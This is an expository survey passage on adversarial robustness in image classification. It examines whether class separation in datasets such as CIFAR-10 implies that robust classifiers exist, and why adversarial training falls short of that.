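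Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, repeated the CIFAR-10 measurement on the training and test images together and found a distance of 0.2118, or 54 of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value. Half that distance is 27 steps, compared with the 8 steps by which the usual attack moves each value. A classifier could in principle withstand any noise up to this half-distance, so they use it as a noise level for testing classifiers against random corruptions.

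### Why separated classes admit a robust classifier

This possibility follows from the existence theorem of Yang and colleagues, which also covers datasets with more than two classes. The robust classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, then by the triangle inequality a move of at most $r$ leaves an input within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other class. The attacker can at best force a tie, as in the two-class case. The proof works for every norm and for classes of any shape.

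The theorem's classifier also picks a label from scores that change gradually around the data. If we divide each distance by $r$, a move of length $r$ changes each score by at most 1. This matters because neural networks, too, compute continuous scores and then pick a label. Yang and colleagues let standard networks train on the test images as well, and thereby showed that such networks can represent classifiers of this kind on three of the datasets.

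### From a sample to the distribution

The theorem applies to every image that can occur, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. The smallest distance between classes in a sample is never less than the distance between the underlying classes, and is usually greater. Removing the images closest to another class increases it further.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none. In CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images is within 0.062 (twice the attack radius) of a training image with another label. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images from the same source would be that close. But this limits only how often new images come close to those 50,000 training images, and the other classes contain many more possible images.

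An experiment with random labels shows how little a passing result can mean. Yang and colleagues reassigned the labels at random and measured the distances between training images again:

| Dataset | Twice the attack radius | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Average distance, real labels | Average distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
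| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

When labels are random, any image can have any label, so the underlying classes coincide and the true distance between them is zero. Yet MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels still pass the test for class separation.

The smallest distances are larger with the real labels, which is some evidence that the real classes are separated. But on CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changes. Much of the measured separation there probably comes from having only 50,000 images in a 3,072-dimensional space, where one very different pixel can put two images far apart in $\ell_\infty$.

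### Linear boundaries and learning

The same random labels show that separated classes can lack a robust margin. Merging the ten random classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five leaves the groups at least 0.125 apart, so some classifier is perfectly robust on these images at twice the usual attack radius.

A linear classifier almost certainly cannot fit a random labelling of 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates each. By Sauer's lemma, linear classifiers in that dimension can produce at most about $2^{16{,}800}$ of the $2^{50{,}000}$ possible labellings.

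For the real labels, the distances do not determine whether a linear boundary on the pixels can separate two classes, with or without an attacker. That would require computing the robust margin of the images, which none of the measurements described here does. The separation of these datasets is therefore not enough to apply the bound of order $\rho_r^2/n$ to them.

Separation also does not determine how many examples a learner needs. A learner with a finite sample can only approximate the nearest-class rule, by giving each new image the label of the nearest training image.

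Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, tested this nearest-neighbour rule with $\ell_\infty$ distances. On test images without any attack, it was right for 79% of MNIST but only 18% of CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On Restricted ImageNet it reached 21%. (The table in the main text of the paper prints the error rates as accuracies, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

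Park and colleagues explain that separation keeps a test image away from training images of other classes but doesn't ensure that a training image of its own class is nearby. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule classifies perfectly if any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes. Real datasets are far from meeting this condition. In every dataset they measured, some images of the same class are at distance 1, the maximum, which means that some pixel value is 0 in one image and 1 in the other.

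They conclude from this, contrary to Yang and colleagues, that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to the input space. That doesn't follow, because their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the poor results come from one learning rule with one distance. Those results are good evidence that separation doesn't make learning easy, but they don't rule out a classifier that is both robust and accurate.

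### Other datasets, norms and feature spaces

Park and colleagues also measured more datasets and other norms. The smallest distances between training images with different labels were:

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 2.40 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.211 | 2.83 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| STL-10 | 0.369 | 15.3 | 1,902 |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Its $\ell_\infty$ distance barely exceeds 0.062, twice the perturbation radius commonly used for CIFAR-10. Its zeros in the other columns imply that some identical images have different labels, but then the $\ell_\infty$ distance would be zero too. Perhaps only the $\ell_\infty$ calculation left out duplicates.

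STL-10 images have 27,648 coordinates, nine times as many as CIFAR-10 images, so their $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ distances are larger. For Restricted ImageNet, Park and colleagues found an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.235 instead of 0.180.

Datasets with more classes have more labelling problems. *OCCAM* (2024) examined 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and found four duplicates with different labels. It also reports that images of different classes are typically a non-zero distance apart in the feature spaces of three networks, under the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. This is a much weaker finding than separation by twice an attack radius, because "typically" allows exceptions and a distance between features cannot be compared directly with the size of a change in pixels.

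A small change in pixels can move an image's features a long way. Park and colleagues measured $\ell_1$ distances in the last feature layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks. For the pair of classes furthest apart, the smallest distance between test and training images was 9.0. After an attack of 8/255 on the test images, the corresponding distance was 1.8, and the network's accuracy fell from 93% to zero. Separated features therefore don't protect a classifier from an attacker who can change its inputs.

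There is less evidence outside image classification. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect adversarial robustness. It found no standard way to measure separation on concrete datasets, and most of the experiments in those papers used only images.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies safety classifiers that work on embeddings, the vectors by which a model represents its inputs. It describes separation with three averages:

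- the silhouette score, which compares each example's mean distance to its own class with its mean distance to the nearest other class;
- the Fisher ratio, the squared distance between the class centres divided by the spread within the classes;
- the share of examples that lie closer to the wrong class centre.

In a large dataset, one pair of identical inputs with different labels would hardly affect any of the three measures, although it would reduce the smallest distance between classes to zero. High scores therefore don't establish $r$-separation.

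Other recent work assumes separation without measuring it. A derivation in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) assumes that image classes are separated by a minimum distance and that attacks are smaller than half that distance. As the paper notes, this excludes images that could belong to two classes or are inherently hard to classify.

### How much the classes overlap

The smallest distance between images of different classes depends on a single pair, so it can be far from typical. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, found that the average Euclidean distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. The closest pair is 2.8 apart. It is more informative to measure how many errors an attacker can force on every possible classifier.

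For two classes, a matching problem gives the exact answer. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) takes $k$ images from each class and computes the distance between every pair of images from different classes. The two images in a pair conflict if they are at most $2r$ apart. The attacker can then turn both into the same input, so a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of them.

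Now pair up conflicting images, using each image at most once, and let $M$ be the largest possible number of pairs. Every classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair, so it fails on at least $M$ of the $2k$ images. It need not fail on more. By a theorem of König on graphs with two sides, removing some set of $M$ images eliminates every conflict. The remaining images of different classes are more than $2r$ apart, so the nearest-class rule is perfectly robust on them. The lowest possible robust loss on the sample is therefore

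$$\mathcal{L}_r^{\min} = \frac{M}{2k}.$$

Suppose each class has 2,000 images, and the only conflicts are between one mislabelled image and 100 images of the other class. Then there are 100 close pairs, but $M = 1$ and the unavoidable loss is 0.025%.

Bhagoji and colleagues derive the result from optimal transport, the theory of matching one distribution with another at the lowest average penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for a pair of conflicting inputs and 1 for any other pair. If the lowest average penalty is $c$, the lowest robust loss is $(1-c)/2$. This version also covers continuous distributions, including Gaussian classes. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same theory to derive further formulas and bounds for the lowest error under attack.

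Bhagoji and colleagues compared classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, using 2,000 training images per class. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the minimum loss on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero up to a radius of 0.5, at which the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, the minimum loss became positive only above 0.2. The closest pair in the full ten-class CIFAR-10 training set conflicts at 0.106, so the smaller two-class sample made the data look better separated.

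Euclidean attacks made classes overlap at smaller radii relative to the size of the images. The radius needed to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure CIFAR-10's classes are the best separated. Yet CIFAR-10 was the hardest to learn robustly. Robust training stopped converging there at a radius of 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

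### Conflicts among three or more classes

With more than two classes, the best possible accuracy under perturbation also depends on whether three or more images can be perturbed to the same input. Suppose three equally likely images come from different classes and each pair conflicts. If all three can become the same input, a classifier can be right on average at most a third of the time. If only two at a time can, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time.

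Dai and colleagues record these groups in a conflict hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two images. Let $q_v$ be the probability that a classifier labels image $v$ correctly under the worst attack. The best classifier solves a linear program:

$$\text{maximise the average of } q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every conflicting group } e, \qquad q_v \ge 0.$$

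The number of groups grows quickly with group size. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with triples. With groups of four, it did not finish within a day.

The larger groups hardly matter at the radii used in practice. At radius 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the computed minimum loss. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues also found that one can ignore high-order interactions between classes without harm, and tested algorithms that ignore them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, 2024).

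The overlap is also concentrated in a few pairs of classes. In Dai and colleagues' two-class comparisons, the digit pairs 4/9 and 7/9 had much higher minimum losses than other pairs at radius 3. On CIFAR-10 at radius 4, birds and deer overlapped most.

They also computed the minimum loss for the digits 1, 4 and 7 with different amounts of training data:

| Euclidean attack radius | Minimum loss, 1,000 images per class | Minimum loss, full training set |
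|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% |

The full training set has about six times as many images, and the minimum loss is higher at every radius. We should expect this because the best classifier for a sample can adapt to that sample, so its loss there is on average at most the best loss on the whole distribution. A large minimum loss on a sample is therefore evidence that robust classification is impossible at that radius, but a minimum of zero is much weaker evidence that it is possible.

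At small radii, the minimum loss is far below the loss of trained models. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 1, Dai and colleagues report a minimum loss of zero, while the best model with a provable guarantee had a loss of 60%. On a three-class version of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images per class, a leading robust training method could not get much below 60% loss on its training images, at a radius where the minimum was close to zero. A shortage of examples cannot explain that loss, because it was measured on the same images used for training.

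## Training experiments on separated data

On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, unlike the three-class version, networks can learn to withstand attacks on nearly all of their training images, but they still fail on many attacked images they have not seen. In an early example from 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a large image classifier that fitted the training set almost perfectly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly.

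The experiments used adversarial training, which updates the network on attacked versions of the training images. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that increases the network's loss and moves back into the permitted ball after any step that leaves it. PGD can miss a successful perturbation, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust loss.

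### Training images and test images

Yang and colleagues trained networks on the four datasets whose class distances they had measured. Adversarial training gave these results:

| Dataset | Smallest class distance divided by twice the attack radius | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 93.5% | 43.5% |
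| SVHN | 1.5 | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 18 | 90.5% | 82.3% |

The classes of SVHN are closer together relative to the attack radius than those of CIFAR-10, yet the SVHN network was more robust on test images. The comparison is not controlled, since the networks and the numbers of images differ, but it provides no evidence that the smallest distance between classes predicts robust accuracy.

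Schmidt and colleagues measured how robust accuracy depends on the number of examples by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack strength, they kept the best result over several training settings. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more examples under attack than without one. This is nearly unavoidable, because an attack can only lower a classifier's accuracy. The results on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, are more informative because standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

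Schmidt and colleagues greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST by replacing the network's first layer with two fixed thresholds, one near each end of the pixel scale. They chose thresholds because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. The original network could have learned these thresholds itself, and fixing them only limits what the network can represent. The original network therefore needed more images because of how it learned, not because smaller samples contained too little information. The thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate pixel values matter.

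### Robust overfitting

The number of training steps matters too. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error falls during adversarial training and then rises again, while the robust training loss keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. It begins soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they report:

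| Dataset | Attack radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. A smaller CIFAR-10 network had a robust test error of 46.9% when 1,000 held-out images determined the stopping point, compared with a minimum of 46.7% at any point in training. Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of newer methods. One of these, TRADES, penalizes changes in the network's output under attack, and its developers had reported a robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% with the same network and attack by stopping basic adversarial training at its best point.

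They also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images. None of these, with training run to the end, worked better than early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, reduced the smaller network's robust error to 40.2%.

Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN it raised robust test accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-10 it helped only TRADES, whose best result rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. With basic adversarial training, dropout narrowed the gap between robust training and test accuracy from 50 points to 44, but only because training accuracy fell, and test accuracy also fell slightly.

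### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The most common benchmark for robust image classification is CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Researchers now usually test models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. Most of the progress since 2020 has come with synthetic training images from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

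The first five results below are from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). The last is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Synthetic images | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
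| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | vision transformer | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Most rows differ in more than the number of images. The transformer, for example, also learned to match the internal representations of a diffusion model, which added 0.7 points. The second and third rows use the same network, but it was trained six times as long for the third. Doubling the training time with one million images added only 0.6 points, so most of the four-point gain between these rows probably came from the additional images.

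*Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still gives the 74% model as the state of the art. Robust models also remain less accurate on unperturbed images, for which *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies of 82% to 94% for robust CIFAR-10 models and 99.4% for its reference model without robust training.

These results complicate the explanation that CIFAR-10 has too few examples. The diffusion models behind the second and third rows learned only from the CIFAR-10 images, so their synthetic images add no information about the classes beyond what the generator's design contributes. Yet training on them raised robust accuracy by 12 points, with a smaller network. The 50,000 real images were enough for at least this much robustness, but ordinary adversarial training did not achieve it.

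More synthetic images give diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images, and fitted the test loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that approaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the paper's best model used. Because the prediction extrapolates so far, it is weak evidence for the exact limit.

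Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model misclassified. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made the image look like another class. If people can classify all the other attacked images, average human accuracy would be about 90%.

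This is consistent with the measured separation of CIFAR-10, which is based on distances between images in the dataset. An attacked image may lie between the classes and resemble neither, but the nearest-class rule would still give it the original label. A robust classifier may therefore exist mathematically and still disagree with people about such images.

### Two spheres a known distance apart

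For real images, we know neither the true distance between classes nor what a robust classifier looks like. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids both problems by using an artificial dataset, whose two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. The classes are exactly 0.3 apart, so the sphere of radius 1.15 is a perfectly robust boundary for Euclidean attacks of up to 0.15. No linear boundary separates the classes, because the convex hull of the outer sphere contains the inner one.

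Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points, without adversarial training. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They then searched for mistakes by moving points along the spheres, so every perturbed point was still a possible input with the same label. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest mistake they found was only 0.18 away. In fewer than 100 dimensions, they found none with the same search.

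High-dimensional geometry explains how mistakes can be so rare and still so close. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $d$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives an average distance of at most 0.10. For this distance to reach 0.15, the error rate has to be below about 0.04%. In 3,072 dimensions it would have to be below about $5 \times 10^{-17}$. Robust learning on the spheres therefore requires almost perfect accuracy.

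A robust classifier exists only at radii of at most 0.15, so the measured distance of 0.18 does not show that the network is vulnerable at a radius where one exists. Gilmer and colleagues searched only on the sphere, so an attacker who can leave it might find closer mistakes.

They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. It rotates the input to $z$ and compares $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ with 1. It is perfectly accurate exactly when all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. The network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points. With one million, most of its coefficients were outside the range, but it made no mistakes on 20 million test points because errors in different coefficients almost always cancelled out.

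More data solved the problem for this network, but the task can be learned from very little. A learner that uses only an input's distance from the centre can find the ideal boundary from one example of each class. Schmidt and colleagues note that the task has only one unknown and suspect that the type of model caused the difficulty. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) supports this with a method based on distances between training points. Two random points are typically about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one, and this difference is enough to build a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest sample.

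Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network at a robust solution, with all its coefficients in the correct range, and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find mistakes again. This was ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, so the experiment does not show that adversarial training would also move away from a robust solution.

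### Are the networks too small?

Classifying separated classes robustly can require a very large network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), by Li, Jin and colleagues, considers two classes in the $d$-dimensional unit cube that are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, with an attack radius of $c\varepsilon$ for a constant $c$ below 1. The classes are linearly separable when there is no attack. The data distribution can be any that gives no region of the classes much less probability than a uniform distribution would. For some such classes, a ReLU network needs a number of parameters exponential in $d$ to bring its robust loss below a fixed constant. Fitting $n$ training examples robustly takes only $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

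To see why, place a grid of points on a hyperplane, each at least $2\varepsilon$ from the others, and give them arbitrary labels. Then move each point a tiny distance to one side of the hyperplane or the other, depending on its label. The hyperplane now separates the classes, but an attacker can move every point back onto it. A robust classifier must therefore give every grid point its assigned label. Because the grid has exponentially many points, no small network can do this for most labellings.

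These classes are linearly separable, but they cannot be linearly $r$-separable at the attack radius. If they were, a linear classifier with $d+1$ parameters would be perfectly robust, and a small ReLU network could represent it. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning from data with a positive robust margin.

Experiments give little support to the idea that network size is the main limit on robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks can represent robust classifiers for the images in three of the four datasets that Yang and colleagues measured. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached a lower robust test error but still overfit. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same amount of computation as the previous record of 70.7%, by training a network less than a third of the size on more images.

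### Is the computation too hard?

Finding a robust classifier may take too long even when one exists and a small sample is enough to determine it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task with this property in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018). A simple linear classifier is accurate on the task, and a learner with unlimited time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples. However, no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier in the statistical query model, where algorithms use only estimated averages over the data.

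Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan removed this restriction on algorithms in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), but they need cryptographic assumptions. One of their constructions assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Another assumes that parities are hard to learn from noisy examples. A parity records whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. They also prove a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier but no efficient algorithm for learning one can serve as a basis for cryptographic tools.

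These tasks, too, lack a linear boundary that is robust at the attack radius. If one existed, the convex program for linear classifiers could efficiently learn a boundary with low robust loss. There is no evidence that classifying photographs of cats and trucks involves solving a cryptographic problem. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also risen by 18 points with better use of data and computation, so the methods of 2020 had not reached a computational limit. Hardness results could still apply to the remaining shortfall.

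### Where gradient descent settles

When many classifiers fit the training data, the training algorithm determines which one the learner gets, and its preference for some classifiers over others is called implicit bias. Frei, Vardi and colleagues studied this bias in networks with one hidden layer in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). Their data form several clusters in nearly perpendicular directions, and each cluster has one of two labels. They prove that gradient descent with very small steps finds a network that is accurate on new data but vulnerable to small Euclidean perturbations, although much more robust networks of the same kind exist.

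*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism. Each hidden unit learns an average of the cluster centres that share a label, instead of learning to recognise an individual cluster.

A simplified example shows how much robustness this loses. It has $k$ perpendicular cluster centres, half of them positive, each at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, with no spread within clusters. Two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a robust classifier exists for Euclidean attacks of up to $\sqrt{d/2}$. A network that compares the input with the sum of the positive centres and the sum of the negative ones can be made to mislabel a centre by moving it slightly more than $\sqrt{d/k}$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, $\sqrt{d/2}$ is about 22.4 and $\sqrt{d/k}$ is 10.

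The smaller distance is also the ordinary margin of the data, because the averages of the positive and negative centres are $2\sqrt{d/k} = 20$ apart. In this example, the network is only as robust as the best linear classifier. At attack radii below 10, the data have a positive robust margin and the network withstands the attack. Between 10 and 22.4, the classes are still $r$-separated but have no robust margin, and the network is not robust, although robust classifiers exist.

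More training data of the same kind would not help here, since the example already gives the network the exact position of every centre. Li, Pan and colleagues prove, however, that a network trained to identify the individual clusters becomes about as robust as the data allow. Min and Vidal obtain a robust network on similar data by changing the function that each hidden unit computes (*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, 2024).

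All three results concern ordinary training, so they help explain why the network that Yang and colleagues trained without attacks had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but not why adversarially trained networks stop at 74%. Robust overfitting is more direct evidence about adversarial training, because the network is more robust partway through training than at the end.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

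Image benchmarks cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows the best robust classifier for a realistic distribution of images. An artificial task with a known robust classifier allows clearer tests:

- Train the same network on a growing supply of new examples. If robust loss falls to zero, the network was large enough and the training method could find the solution with enough data.
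- Start adversarial training from a robust solution. If the network leaves it even with unlimited new examples, neither its size nor a shortage of data is to blame.
- Give a different algorithm the same examples. If it succeeds in reasonable time, the examples were sufficient and the computation was feasible.

The sphere experiments come close to all three tests, but they don't use adversarial training in the first two. For images, experiments with synthetic data provide a version of the third test, in which the alternative algorithm first trains a generator.

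None of these experiments isolates the effect of the robust margin. Gilmer and colleagues called their outer radius of 1.3 arbitrary and did not study other distances in detail. Schmidt and colleagues varied the attack radius, which changes both the robust margin, for data that have one, and the attacks used in training. No published experiment with neural networks appears to vary the robust margin while keeping the ordinary margin, the dimension and the number of examples fixed.

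Rotating the data would make such an experiment possible for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. As in the earlier example with two points, a rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can greatly change the robust margin. If a fully connected network starts from random Gaussian weights, ordinary gradient descent learns equally well in every orientation, so standard accuracy would stay the same. An experimenter could train the network adversarially at several rotations and measure how many examples it needs to reach a given robust accuracy. If the robust margin matters for neural networks as it does in the bound for linear classifiers, the network should need more examples as the margin shrinks.
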